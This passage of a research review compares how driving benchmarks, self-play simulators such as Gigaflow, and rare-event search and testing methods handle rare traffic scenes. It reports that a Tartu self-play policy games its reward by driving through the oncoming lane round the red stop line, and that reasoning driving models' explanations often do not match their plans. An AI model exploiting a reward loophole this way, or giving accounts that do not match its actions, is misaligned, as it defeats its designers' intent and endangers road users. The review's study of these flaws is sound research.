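Another part of SemanticPlan did keep the people live, but it tested only IDM and two versions of IDM that used advice from a language model. The advice raised the overall score from 0.353 to 0.389. When the language model could also make the car stop, the penalty for entering off-limits areas fell from 0.574 to 0.146, but the car stopped so often that its overall score dropped to 0.309.

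### Matched ordinary and unusual routes

A planner that scores low in a strange scene might have failed on that stretch of road anyway. To isolate the effect of the strangeness, *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 100 pairs of routes in CARLA, a widely used open-source driving simulator. Both routes in a pair have the same location and traffic, but one contains a standard CARLA situation and the other changes a single thing, such as replacing a pedestrian with a deer. The changes cover 17 new types of scene, which developers are not allowed to train on. The success and collision rates quoted earlier for AutoAgent0 come from this benchmark, which is also called Fail2Drive.

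The success rates of seven learned models fell by an average of 22.8% relative to the ordinary routes. The success rate of SimLingo, which uses a vision-language model, fell from 79.3% to 55.0%. For the four strongest models, the size of the fall, measured with an average of success rate and driving score, depended on what had changed.

| What the unusual route required | Average fall in combined score |
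|---|---|
| A new kind of behaviour, such as waiting at a completely blocked road | 53.6% |
| Steering around an unfamiliar obstacle | 33.6% |
| Slowing or stopping for something that looks different | 7.2% |
| Ignoring something irrelevant, such as a crowd on the pavement | Small |

Many of these failures look like the shortcuts that Spencer and colleagues warned about. PlanT 2.0, a learned planner that receives exact object positions from the simulator, scored a perfect 100 in one roadworks scene, but 0 after the researchers removed the traffic cones and left the large warning sign. It had apparently learned to change lanes for cones, whether or not the road was blocked. On another route, it swerved around a single mailbox that wasn't in its way. SimLingo collided in 87% of the scenes in which people were walking along the road ahead of it, and its written commentary often described a car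 or cyclist that wasn't there.

Better perception alone wouldn't have prevented these drops. PlanT 2.0 had the correct position of every object and still fell from 85.0% to 58.0%, the largest relative drop of the seven.

A rule-based planner called PDMLite-F2D also received exact positions, and its score fell only from 97.0% to 95.3%. But Gerstenecker and colleagues had extended its rules to handle these scenes, partly to prove that each one was solvable. The result is therefore good evidence that engineers can write rules for situations they have thought of, but not that those rules can handle unexpected ones. PDM-Closed lost more than half its score on interPlan, where other people had designed the unexpected situations.

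Newer learned models do better on both the ordinary and the unusual routes in Fail2Drive. *AutoAgent0* reports that BridgeDrive completed 95.0% of the ordinary routes and 75.0% of the unusual ones, compared with 61.1% for the best of the original seven models. BridgeDrive's success rate still fell by about a fifth on the unusual routes. AutoAgent0's additions shrank the gap much more for SparseDriveV2, which completed 74.0% of the ordinary routes and 52.7% of the unusual ones without them, and 85.7% and 81.0% with them.

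### Human ratings of Waymo's rare scenes

CARLA's graphics and traffic are artificial, so researchers also need tests on real recordings. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) provides 4,021 segments of Waymo driving, each 20 seconds long and filmed by eight cameras. The segments include cut-ins, debris, cyclists losing control and complicated junctions.

The team searched its logs with hand-written criteria and a vision-language model. In a check of 6.4 million miles, the search picked out 6,888 miles, or 0.1%. Human reviewers kept about 30% of those, so "rare" here means roughly 0.03% of the distance driven. Someone who drives 10,000 miles a year would cover about three such miles. These scenes are far more common than the once-in-100-million-miles events that dominate the argument about data.

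The researchers wanted a score that would accept more than one good response. For each scene, raters find the moment when the problem becomes visible. An existing model then generates up to 64 possible paths for the next five seconds, and the raters choose three varied ones to score. Each path starts with 10 points. It loses 2 for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time and 1 for needless braking or inefficiency, and the raters can deduct more if several faults occur together. At least one of the three paths must be acceptable, which means scoring 6 or more.

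A planner's path then gets the score of the rated path it matches. At speeds above about 40 km/h, a match after three seconds means being within 1 metre of the rated path sideways and 4 metres forwards or backwards. Outside those limits the score falls steeply, but never below 4, even for a plan that turns right where all three rated paths turn left.

These tolerances are wide for a near-collision. In the debris example, braking at 5 m/s² is just enough to keep the automated car from hitting the car that has swerved in. A plan that puts the automated car 4 metres further forward after three seconds would cause a collision, yet it could receive the same score as the plan that avoids one.

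The submissions that Xu and colleagues describe in detail scored between 7.54 and 7.99. Poutine, the best of them, was trained with reinforcement learning that used this same score as the reward. In a separate experiment, training Waymo's simple baseline on the rare segments raised its score only from 7.14 to 7.22, and giving it more cameras added another 0.08. The small gain from the rare segments suggests that a couple of thousand examples don't greatly improve a planner, though real improvements would also look small if the scale compresses differences between planners.

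WOD-E2E is an open-loop test, so it doesn't show how other drivers would have reacted to a plan, such as how the driver behind would have responded to hard braking. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, but they chose an open-loop test because realistic simulation of camera images takes too much computing power.

### FluidTest's objection to the scores

In *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (June 2026) argue that scores like Poutine's, which was nearly 8, have become saturated, so good and bad planners look alike and dangerous plans go unnoticed. In their method, FluidTest, annotators see a planner's path beside the recorded drive and judge whether the planner's path adds a danger. Software and human reviewers then sort the dangers into 32 types based on California's driver handbook.

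On 151 WOD-E2E scenes, 65% of Poutine's plans added at least one danger, compared with 51% for RAP, another leading planner. Poutine's paths were closer to the recorded ones on average, even though more of its plans added a danger. Of the plans rated highest under Waymo's method, 40% added a danger.

FluidTest's 65% figure counts poor driving quality as well as collision risk, and annotators were told to include anything that might plausibly go wrong. About 33% of Poutine's plans had a quality fault, and 17% added a collision risk. For RAP, the figures were 29% and 9%. The team tested its own reconstruction of Poutine because the original code wasn't public. Three researchers on the project largely agreed with one another, but outside annotators were less consistent.

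Sun and colleagues also claim that FluidTest identifies scenes that are hard for every planner. The scenes it flagged for different planners overlapped by 73%, compared with 25% for the worst tenth of scenes under Waymo's ratings. This comparison is skewed in FluidTest's favor because it flags more than half of all scenes, which produces more overlap by chance. Random selections of 65% and 51% of the scenes would overlap by about 40%, and two random tenths by about 5%.

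Their criticism of simulators is more persuasive. Simulated drivers often give way whatever happens, so a planner can accelerate when it should yield and still avoid a crash. nuPlan's standard traffic has this weakness, since an IDM car brakes as soon as the tested car enters its lane. Hallgarten and colleagues tried to correct for this by adding assertive drivers who react only once the tested car has fully merged, but neither kind of simulated driver is ever distracted.

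FluidTest is also open-loop, so it doesn't solve that problem either. It relies on people to imagine how traffic would respond, which may be more realistic than using a formula but is harder to check.

### When a model's reasoning and its plan disagree

Some recent driving models write out their reasoning before they produce a path. In *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026) tested whether a sensible explanation shows that a model has understood a rare scene. They used KITScenes LongTail, a set of 1,000 unusual scenes they had recorded over two years, including road closures, accidents, bad weather and overtaking at more than 100 km/h.

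A small classifier extracted the steering and speed changes from each model's explanation, and the researchers compared them with the model's planned path. Depending on the model, at least one of the four described actions was missing from the path in 50% to 97% of scenes. For example, an explanation might describe slowing down and moving left because the lane is partly closed, while the planned path continues straight at the same speed.

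Models that reason planned better overall than older end-to-end networks. Alpamayo 2 produced the best plans, but its path fully matched its explanation in only 14% of scenes. When the two disagreed, the explanation was usually right, and converting the described actions directly into a path typically gave a better plan. Wagner and colleagues also scrambled the reasoning until it made no sense, but this had little effect on the plans.

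So a network can contain a good response to a rare situation and still not drive that way. This supports the view that such behaviour can be learned, but it also means developers can't use a model's explanation as proof of what the car will do.

### Unusual objects and other people's reactions

The next table gives the main results. Each test uses its own scale and scenes, so only scores in the same row are comparable.

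| Test | Measure | Learned | Rule-based | Do others react to the tested car? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuPlan (Dauner and colleagues) | Closed-loop score out of 100 | 50 to 72 | 77 and 92 | Cars do, by formula |
| interPlan (Hallgarten and colleagues) | Closed-loop score out of 100 | 4 to 25 | 31 to 42 | Cars do, by formula; jaywalkers set off as the car approaches |
| SemanticPlan, collision part (Gu and colleagues) | Progress and safety, up to 1 | 0.24 to 0.62 | 0.41 and 0.64 | Cars do, by formula; pedestrians don't |
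| Fail2Drive (Gerstenecker and colleagues) | Fall in success on unusual routes | 11.5% to 31.8% | 1.8%, with rules extended for these scenes | Yes, by script |
| WOD-E2E (Xu and colleagues) | Rater score, from 4 to 10 | 7.54 to 7.99 | Not tested | No |
| FluidTest (Sun and colleagues) | Plans that add no danger | 35% to 49% | Not tested | No |
| KITScenes LongTail (Wagner and colleagues) | Scenes where reasoning and plan fully match | 3% to 50% | Not tested | No |

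Fail2Drive provides the clearest evidence that the learned planners in current research often depend on familiar cues and lose much of their ability when those cues change. How far this applies to Tesla, Wayve or Waymo is uncertain, because no developer has published results from its production software on these benchmarks. Dauner and colleagues trained their planners on about 177,000 scenes from a 1,300-hour collection, far less than Tesla's fleet could supply. A much larger and more varied data set might stop planners from associating cones with lane changes.

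A rule-based planner's scores depend heavily on whether the people who wrote its rules anticipated the scene. PDM-Closed remains very hard to beat at following a lane without hitting anything, but all its nuPlan results rely on perfect information about its surroundings.

There is much less evidence about interaction. Most of Fail2Drive's hardest scenes involve unusual stationary objects, such as hay bales across the road or a wall printed with a picture of a road. All four of the strongest models drove into that wall or crashed trying to avoid it, but the outcome didn't depend on other drivers' decisions. One scene comes closer to testing interaction. In it, another vehicle takes the tested car's right of way, and SimLingo and PlanT 2.0 cope better when it is an emergency vehicle than when it is an ordinary car. They seem to have learned that only emergency vehicles take the right of way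 from others, which would be a dangerous assumption when a driver swerves around debris.

None of these tests reproduces the whole debris problem. nuPlan and SemanticPlan also penalise only collisions that are the tested car's fault, so if a planner braked at 8 m/s² and caused the inattentive van driver to hit the car from behind, it would probably lose no points for the crash.

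## Driving policies trained against copies of themselves

Most of the learned planners in those tests copied human drivers. *Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2022) measured how much adding reinforcement learning helps in difficult scenes.

The researchers, most of them at Waymo, used more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second scenes. A separate model ranked the scenes by how likely one of Waymo's planners was to crash or nearly crash in them. The researchers then trained a policy to match the human driver and penalised it for coming within a metre of another vehicle or the road edge. A failure in the table is a collision or a departure from the road.

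| Training method | Failures in the hardest 1% of scenes | Failures in all scenes | Distance covered, relative to the human driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.8% | 3.6% | 98% |
| Imitation while driving in the simulator | 4.2% | 2.5% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 4.3% | 5.6% | 71% |
| Imitation and reinforcement learning | 2.6% | 2.8% | 88% |

In the hardest scenes, the combination of imitation and reinforcement learning failed 38% less often than the better imitation method. Across all scenes, it had no advantage, and it covered less distance. Reinforcement learning alone made the car swerve more and accelerate abruptly. In one scene, the car slowed down in a junction and the car behind ran into it.

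The other road users followed recorded paths, so they couldn't react to the car. In 15 of 40 failures the team examined for the combined policy, a recorded road user hit the car because the car was no longer where the human driver had been. This happened in 6 of 40 failures for the better imitation method. A policy that drives differently from humans needs traffic that can respond to it, which self-play provides.

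### How Gigaflow works

Researchers on later self-play projects usually compare their work with Gigaflow, a simulator that a team at Apple built. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) used it to train a driving policy without human driving data.

The Gigaflow simulator runs 38,400 small worlds at once, each a stretched, skewed or mirrored version of one of eight invented road maps. In each world, it places between 1 and 150 road users at random positions and gives each a destination, but it doesn't script their encounters.

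Every 0.3 simulated seconds, each road user receives information about nearby lanes, road edges and traffic lights, along with the size, position and speed of up to 20 other road users. It doesn't receive their destinations or driving styles. One neural network chooses an action for each road user from 12 combinations of changes in forward and sideways acceleration. The simulator then moves the road users and calculates their rewards.

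A second network, called the critic, estimates how much more reward a road user will receive from its current situation onward. Training makes an action more likely in similar situations if it leads to more reward than the critic estimated, and less likely if it leads to less.

The critic can help a policy learn caution, even though successful caution leaves no event to learn from. Suppose that cars boxed in between a tailgater and a careless neighbour crash more often than others. The critic learns to give a low value to being boxed in, even on the many occasions when nothing happens. Easing off then earns credit immediately, because it moves the car into a situation with a higher value. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues examined Gigaflow's critic and found that it gave low values to taking a corner too fast and to being stationary in front of an approaching car.

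Most moments in simulated traffic are still routine. Gigaflow discards the roughly 80% in which the outcome was almost exactly what the critic expected. This more than doubled training speed, from 0.53 million to 1.2 million steps a second, and the resulting policy also scored higher on a CARLA benchmark. Liu and Feng's theorem about ordinary examples drowning out rare ones predicts such a benefit.

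### Nine reward terms and many kinds of driver

The reward's nine terms cover reaching destinations, collisions, leaving the road, harsh acceleration, lane position and direction, forward progress, reversing, crossing a stop line on a red light, and time taken.

Gigaflow gives each driver its own random weights for most of these terms. A collision at v metres per second costs

w + 0.1v,

where w is between 0 and 3. At 20 m/s, a collision costs the most careful driver 5 points and the least careful 2, while reaching a destination earns 1. Some drivers hardly mind running red lights, and a few are willing to drive against the traffic. The network receives the weights of the driver it is controlling, so a developer can ask the finished policy for a cautious style without retraining it. Because other drivers' weights are hidden, it has to be ready for careless ones.

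The team also deliberately added mistakes. Up to 5% of drivers occasionally receive no information about other vehicles, and up to 10% brake sharply at random moments. Training leaves out these drivers' experience, so the policy learns to cope with them without learning to drive like them.

A full training run covers 1.6 billion km (about a billion miles), five times the distance Waymo's cars have driven without a human driver. It takes less than ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. At the quoted cost of under $5 per million km, the run costs less than $8,000.

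### Why rare conflicts become common

At the rate assumed for the debris example, one case in 200 million miles, Gigaflow's whole run would contain only five cases. But simulated traffic doesn't have to match real rates. If cars swerved in dangerously once in 1,000 miles instead of once in 100,000, and vans followed too closely 10% of the time instead of 1%, the same run would contain 5,000.

Gigaflow raises the rate of conflict in several ways. On its smallest map, 150 vehicles share 4 km of lane, or one every 27 metres. In a fifth of episodes it switches off all the traffic lights, so vehicles have to negotiate every junction without them. Early in training, conflicts also arise because the network has not yet learned to drive. A single encounter provides experience from several viewpoints, since the same network may control the car that swerves, the car it swerves in front of and the van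 behind.

By Mobileye's formula, making an event 1,000 times more common reduces the training needed by a factor of up to a million. This strongly answers the claim that dangerous interactions are too rare to learn from, provided the simulator can represent them. Gigaflow can represent a van driver who doesn't see the car ahead. However, it has stationary vehicles but no debris, and its cars can't go faster than 30 m/s, the speed in the debris example.

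### What the policy can do

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested one policy on three benchmarks without training it on any of them. It scored 93.8 in nuPlan's reactive traffic, compared with 92.2 for the previous best planner. On Longest6, a set of long CARLA routes, it scored 92, against 83 for a hand-written expert. In Waymax, Waymo's simulator, it collided in 0.43% of about 44,000 scenes, against 4.6% for the best earlier imitation planner in the comparison.

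The team examined all 15 of the policy's collisions in nuPlan and blamed none of them on the policy. Nine were unavoidable because of faulty starting positions or sensor noise, four involved pedestrians who walked into the car without reacting to it, and two involved other drivers running red lights, though a defensive human driver might have avoided those two.

Some scripted tests came closer to the debris example. When another vehicle cut in aggressively, the car changed lanes to avoid it. When a tailgater accelerated towards it, the car briefly moved into the oncoming lane to get out of the way. Nobody had written a rule for either manoeuvre, and RSS doesn't weigh a collision behind against one in front, which this policy learned to do. But the threat was already visible in both tests, so neither shows a car making room for a neighbouring vehicle that might swerve later.

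Gigaflow's most quoted result is that its cars drove more than 3 million km, or 17.5 years of continuous driving, between incidents, meaning any collision or departure from the road. American drivers average about 829,000 km per police-reported crash, but the two figures aren't comparable. In the Gigaflow test, every driver was a copy of the policy set to its cautious style, and the cars averaged only about 20 km/h. The team also removed the random disturbances to the cars' movement, had the policy make decisions more often, used ordinary traffic lights and padded each car's apparent size by 10 cm on each side. The result shows that cautious copies can share a road for a very long time without incident, which is useful in a traffic simulator, but it isn't an estimate of how often the policy would crash among people.

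Training for longer doesn't necessarily help a policy cope with other kinds of traffic. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) trained policies for up to 100 billion steps and tested them both against copies of themselves and among cars that followed the IDM formula. The extra training didn't close the gap in performance between the two tests. According to the paper, Gigaflow's randomised rewards solve this problem by exposing the policy to many styles of driving.

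More recent work also adds rare scenes by hand. In *TerraZero*, Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026) at Applied Intuition, a simulation software company, put crashed vehicles, roadworks and jaywalkers into their self-play worlds. They claim the first fully learned policy to reach the top of both nuPlan and interPlan. Earlier learned planners had scored between 4 and 25 on interPlan. If the claim holds up, rule-based planners no longer lead on interPlan. But interPlan's scenes consist largely of the same hazards that were added in training, so the result is weaker evidence about situations that nobody thought to add.

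### Traffic rules that emerged in Tartu

Self-play worked less well in a replication at the University of Tartu in Estonia. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained two policies on a detailed map of Tartu, using most of Gigaflow's reward terms. Their policies had CARLA driving scores between 17 and 30, while Gigaflow scored 92 to 99 on the same three sets of routes.

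The comparison is uneven because the Tartu networks were about a tenth of the size, had not been trained on CARLA's maps, and had 57 and 630 years of driving experience instead of 9,500. The better of the two, a transformer, had only 16 collisions with vehicles or pedestrians across all the CARLA runs, which the researchers consider broadly similar to Gigaflow's record. Most of the lost points were for breaking traffic rules and failing to complete routes. The researchers watched the recordings to find out why.

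| Traffic rule | What the transformer policy did |
|---|---|
| Turn from the correct lane | Did so in 127 of 128 scenes, though it often moved over late for left turns |
| Let a waiting pedestrian cross | Stopped in 39% of 64 scenes |
| Give way to a pedestrian already crossing | Did so in 85% of scenes, usually by driving behind the pedestrian without stopping |
| Give way to traffic on the main road | The side-road car gave way in 41% of 63 scenes |

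The policy probably learned to turn from the correct lane because it was rewarded for driving near the centre of a lane and avoiding collisions. The reward had no term for giving way to pedestrians, only a penalty for hitting them, so the policy learned not to drive into them, which is only part of what the law and good manners require.

Stop signs had no reward attached either. Sisask and colleagues left it out deliberately because their map didn't distinguish stop signs from the much more common give-way signs. In 62% of the 117 stop-sign violations they watched, the car had nobody to give way to and drove on. In 24% it stopped for other traffic, but in the wrong place. In the remaining 14% it didn't stop and created a dangerous situation.

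The policy learned to exploit the reward at traffic lights. The simulator penalized cars for crossing the red stop line, but drew the line only across the lanes entering the junction. Some cars drove round the end of the line through the oncoming lane and entered the junction on red without a penalty. This accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations that the researchers examined. The rest happened because CARLA and the training simulator defined a violation differently.

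Engineers could close this loophole by also penalising a car for being in the junction on red, as the Tartu team suggests. The loophole's existence is more worrying than its effect on the score, because the penalty seemed to express the traffic rule, yet the policy learned to avoid it with a manoeuvre more dangerous than an ordinary red-light violation. The Tartu researchers can't explain why Gigaflow had few red-light violations with what they believe was a very similar reward.

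They also measured how much a careful driver could compensate for a careless one. Each simulated driver had a collision penalty set at random between 0 and 1. In 49% of collisions, at least one driver had a penalty below 0.1, though only 19% of random pairs would include such a driver. The other driver's penalty made little difference, so in this experiment, valuing safety more highly did little to help a driver compensate for someone else's mistakes.

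### Two ways to give way

A driving policy can score perfectly in self-play and still have a serious fault, because drivers need to agree on who goes first. Suppose a car on a main road and a car on a side road reach a junction together, and each can go or wait. The first number in each cell is the main-road car's score, and the second is the side-road car's.

| | Side-road car goes | Side-road car waits |
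|---|---|---|
| **Main-road car goes** | −100, −100 | 1, 0 |
| **Main-road car waits** | 0, 1 | −1, −1 |

The outcome is stable if the main-road car always goes and the side-road car always waits, or the reverse, because neither car can do better by changing only its own behaviour. Human traffic law requires the first arrangement, but nothing in the scores favours it.

Now suppose that self-play settles on the second. A policy that is on each road equally often scores an average of 0.5 against its copies, the same as it would under the human rule. When it is on the main road and meets a human on the side road, both wait and each loses a point. When it is on the side road, it pulls out in front of a human who expects to go first, and each loses 100. Its average with human drivers therefore falls to −50.5, and testing against copies would never reveal this.

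The scores are invented, and a human driver would often manage to brake. But the Tartu cars did learn something other than the human rule. They had no collisions in the 63 give-way scenes, yet the main-road car gave way to the side-road car 59% of the time. When Sisask and colleagues hid the lines that mark who should give way, the outcome changed in only one scene. The copies apparently used each other's positions and speeds to decide who should go, which worked because they all decided in the same way.

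Gigaflow's hidden driving styles should make a policy less dependent on such conventions, since it can't reliably predict what any particular driver will do. But all the styles come from one network, so they may still share habits that people don't have.

### Adding a pinch of human driving

A more direct remedy is to keep self-play close to human behaviour. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) found in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* that half an hour of recorded human driving was enough to make a difference.

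They first trained a small imitation policy on the recordings and froze it. Self-play then minimised

L + λ·KL(human‖policy),

where L is the usual reinforcement-learning loss. The KL term measures how far the policy's action probabilities are from those of the imitation policy, and λ sets how much this matters. The reward was much simpler than Gigaflow's: 1 point for reaching the destination, and −1 for a collision or leaving the road.

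The give-way game suggests why so little data could be enough. If two conventions earn the same reward, even a slight preference for human actions can make training settle on the human one. The car learns to avoid crashes through self-play, so it doesn't have to learn that from the recordings. The recordings also can't contain many rare events, since half an hour at 30 miles per hour is only 15 miles.

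Cornelisse and colleagues tested the policies among replayed human traffic in 10,000 new scenes and compared them with SMART, an imitation model trained on 52 days of driving.

| Result | Self-play alone | Self-play with 30 minutes of human data | Imitation on 52 days of human data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions the car caused | 2.1% | 0.7% | 1.6% |
| All collisions | 2.7% | 2.0% | 4.4% |
| Left the road | 0.6% | 1.4% | 1.1% |
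| Reached the destination without incident | 96.7% | 96.8% | 65.4% |

The human data cut at-fault collisions by two-thirds and made the remaining ones milder. The share of at-fault collisions with an impact above 15 mph, where serious injury becomes much more likely, fell from 23.3% to 2.0%. The cars also left longer gaps and gave way more often. Policies trained by self-play alone had tended to rush, because reinforcement learning usually gives more weight to earlier rewards.

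However, the overall success rate barely changed. The car left the road more than twice as often, and collisions that weren't its fault rose from 0.6% to 1.3%. It may be unfair to count some of these collisions, because the other cars replayed recorded driving and couldn't react. In the 200 hardest interactive scenes, the at-fault collision rate was 2.1% to 2.8%, three to four times the average. Thirty minutes of human data helps with ordinary coordination, but tight interactions remain harder.

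*SPACeR* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) had already tried a larger human reference. During self-play, the policy received more reward for actions that were likely under an imitation model trained on recorded traffic. On Waymo's measure of realistic traffic, where higher is better, plain self-play scored 0.710, SPACeR 0.741 and the best imitation model 0.766. SPACeR's small network also ran about ten times as fast as the imitation models, which makes it attractive for simulating traffic. A realism score doesn't establish safety. In the later study by Cornelisse and colleagues, SMART was the most realistic model but finished far fewer scenes without incident.

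### The designers' choices

With self-play, nobody has to write down what a car should do in each situation, but people still decide what counts as good driving and how often other simulated drivers make mistakes. Those choices can determine whether the car learns to drive defensively.

Suppose that a swerve follows in one of every 10,000 situations where a van is close behind and another car is just ahead in the next lane, as in the earlier example of recordings, and that every such swerve leads to a crash unless the car has already eased off, which delays it by one second. If the reward subtracts 1 point for a crash and 0.001 for a second's delay, easing off loses 0.001 points and saves an average of only 0.0001, so training will produce a car that carries on. If the designers raise the crash penalty to 20, easing off saves an average of 0.002 points and training will favour it. Making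 simulated drivers swerve 20 times as often would have the same effect. Both changes are human judgements about how cautious the car should be, although neither is an instruction to ease off.

Invented mistakes also differ from real ones. Gigaflow's inattentive drivers fail to see other vehicles at times unrelated to the traffic. Real drivers are more likely to look at their phones in a slow queue, and may brake in panic when they look up. Gigaflow also represents pedestrians and cyclists as very small vehicles with the same steering physics as a car. *SHRED* (2026) gives each type of road user its own way of moving and its own rewards, which should make their behaviour more varied but doesn't guarantee that they will make the mistakes people make.

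Perception is the largest omission. Gigaflow and the Tartu policies receive a list of road users and their positions instead of camera images. Gigaflow limits how many other road users a driver can detect, and its policy coped with some faulty detections in nuPlan, but Cusumano-Towner and colleagues say that an operational system would need much closer modelling of sensors. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports that earlier self-play results in driving all used this kind of input, and describes a policy trained on simulated images instead. Yin et al. (2026), in *Pictura*, also generate a driver's-eye view, drawn with boxes, lanes and lines to make it fast enough for self-play. A policy trained on such drawings can learn how traffic moves as seen from a car, but not how to recognise objects in real camera images.

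### From simulation to the road

Gigaflow, the Tartu project, and Cornelisse and colleagues tested their policies only in simulation, so they demonstrate transfer from one simulated world to another. Gigaflow's result is the most impressive because its policy transferred from eight invented maps to real street layouts and recorded traffic without further training.

A policy can fail even when it is moved from one simulator to another. The early Tartu policies made no meaningful progress in CARLA because its cars responded differently to the steering and accelerator. Sisask and colleagues fixed this by varying both responses by up to 10% during training, without including the variation in the policy's inputs. They hope to put a policy in a real car in Tartu, but say that it still collides too often and follows traffic rules too inconsistently. Cornelisse and colleagues consider it an open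 question how far performance among replayed and formula-driven cars carries over to the road.

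## Finding and generating rare events for training and testing

Self-play makes dangerous encounters common by generating traffic from scratch. Other developers search recordings of real driving for the few moments worth learning from, then rebuild and vary them in a simulator. These developers take a position between the two camps. They accept that a network can learn rare interactions but don't assume it will learn them from whatever a fleet happens to record, so they think someone has to find or make the examples.

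### Searching fleet recordings

Finding rare events requires a large store of recordings and a way to recognise useful ones. Developers can use preset triggers, as Tesla does, and can also look for scenes that the current software gets wrong.

*World Engine* (2026), a training method that its developers also tried on Huawei's driver-assistance system, starts by finding scenes that a planner is likely to fail. The researchers trained a planner on about 50,000 nuPlan scenes, had it plan a path through each, and checked whether the path would have hit the recorded traffic or left the road. They found 5,340 likely failures, about one scene in ten. These scenes are rare only compared with the rest of the data set.

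Waymo uses a separate AI system, the Critic, to continuously search millions of road miles a week for driving that is unsafe, illegal or uncomfortable. Other software labels the relevant recordings, and the company then retrains its models and tests them in simulation.

A search can only return what the fleet has recorded, and drivers usually prevent the crash. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026), from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, points out that when a risky interaction does appear in a driving log, it almost always ends safely. A network trained on such logs gets many examples of avoided crashes and very few of the crashes that would have happened otherwise. Searching for the software's own failures also misses risky plans that happened to end safely. If the software carries on with a van close behind and a car just ahead in the next lane, its plan passes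 the check as long as that car doesn't swerve, even though a swerve could have caused a crash.

### Average loss and worst-scenario loss

Finding a failure doesn't guarantee that training will fix it. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, E[ℓ], over all examples. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua use the example of a fallen motorcyclist to show why this is the wrong target for safety.

Suppose one example in 10 million shows a fallen rider, and the software fails on nine out of ten of those examples. On all other examples it fails once in a million. Its overall failure rate is then 1.09 in a million. If it learned to stop for every fallen rider, the rate would drop to 1.00 in a million. Removing a tenth of the ordinary failures would reduce the rate slightly more, so training that aims to lower the overall rate puts little weight on fallen riders.

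An older technique called boosting concentrates on the examples with the highest loss. In the extreme, it minimises max ℓ, the loss on the single worst example. That example may well be a mislabelled frame, and the software would then put its effort into learning a mistake. Mobileye's alternative, Scenario Boosting, looks for the worst average over a named type of situation:

min_θ max_s E_(x,y)∼G(s) [ℓ(f_θ(x), y)].

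Here θ stands for the network's adjustable values, s is a named scenario, such as "motorcycle rider head-on to traffic", and G(s) is a source of many variations of it. Each variation has an input x and a correct answer y. The fallen rider now has a failure rate of 0.9, by far the worst of any scenario, so training concentrates on it. One mislabelled frame among 1,000 good variations has little effect.

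Taken literally, this objective does not account for how often a scenario occurs or whether anyone could have prevented the crash. If a car is boxed in on a motorway and a neighbouring car drives into it, the loss stays high however well the boxed-in car drives, and training could get stuck on that scenario. A developer has to exclude such cases or measure the loss against what a good driver could have achieved.

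The result also depends on how broadly each scenario is defined. Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) leaves out "black swans", combinations so unusual that they will practically never recur. "A car swerves in while another follows closely" has many examples. If the definition also includes debris, a phone and a lorry blocking the escape lane, the same event may count as a black swan.

### Mobileye's Meteor

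Mobileye's Meteor is an AI agent that searches for these scenarios automatically. It works on millions of hours of driving, and Mobileye receives daily uploads from more than 8 million vehicles. A vision-language model has described each clip in about 120 words and scored it for qualities such as rarity and visibility. Meteor then works through a loop:

1. It examines a failure and proposes a cause. In one of Mobileye's examples, the software seems to overlook pedestrians unless it can see a head, a torso and legs.
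2. It writes searches that should find more cases, such as "torso visible, no legs", and retrieves the matching clips.
3. It runs the current network on those clips. If the loss is significantly worse than average, it accepts the proposed cause.
4. It sends the clips to be used in retraining. Where there are too few, a simulator called Genario generates more, with different weather, light and obstacle positions.

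Partly hidden pedestrians are harder to detect than most things on the road, so almost any network would do worse than average on them. The test in the third step therefore shows that the group is difficult, but not that the missing legs are the reason. A better test would compare pairs of generated scenes that differ only in whether the legs are visible, and Genario seems well suited to producing them.

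Mobileye has not published a measured safety gain from Meteor. Its posts explain the method and show examples, but they don't give failure rates before and after retraining for any scenario. Its worked examples are also about detecting pedestrians and obstacles. Mobileye lists unusual interactions in dense traffic among Meteor's targets, but it doesn't show how Meteor's retraining loop would handle a case where the right action depends on the driver behind.

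### Accelerated testing

Developers also need rare events to estimate how often a car running their software will crash. The obvious method is to simulate situations at their real-world frequencies and count the crashes. Estimating a one-in-a-million crash probability to within 10%, with 95% confidence, takes about 380 million runs this way.

Importance sampling makes dangerous situations more common in the test and then corrects for having done so. Let p(g) be the real probability of a situation g, and q(g) its probability in the test. After N runs, the estimated crash probability is

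P ≈ (1/N) Σ I(gᵢ) · p(gᵢ)/q(gᵢ),

where I is 1 if the run ends in a crash and 0 if it doesn't.

In the debris example, a van is close behind 1% of the time and its driver is looking at a phone 5% of the time. A tester could raise both figures to 50% and simulate 1,000 swerves. About 250 of them would have a distracted driver close behind. If 100 of those end in a crash, and no other runs do, each crash gets a weight of (0.01/0.5) × (0.05/0.5) = 0.002. The estimated crash rate is 100 × 0.002/1,000 = 0.0002, or one crash in 5,000 swerves. At the original rates, the tester would need about 555,000 runs for an equally precise estimate.

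The method depends on two things that the tester can't learn from the runs. Sarkar and Czarnecki (2019), in *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles*, explain that q must be above zero wherever a crash is possible. If the test never includes a lorry in the escape lane, the estimate leaves out the crashes it would cause. The tester's figures for the real probabilities must also be right. If van drivers actually look at their phones 10% of the time, the true crash rate is twice the estimate.

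Sarkar and Czarnecki tried to find dangerous behaviour systematically. They modelled drivers who cut in as giving different weights to distance, time to collision and speed, then searched eight driving styles for the ones most likely to cause a crash. Their method was about 10,000 times as fast as plain sampling.

The best-known result came four years later, in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023). The simulated drivers also have to learn when to do something dangerous, which is difficult because most of their experience is uneventful. The team deleted the moments that had no bearing on safety and joined up the critical ones before training. Michigan Engineering (2023) says that test vehicles then meet more rare events in less time, which makes testing much cheaper.

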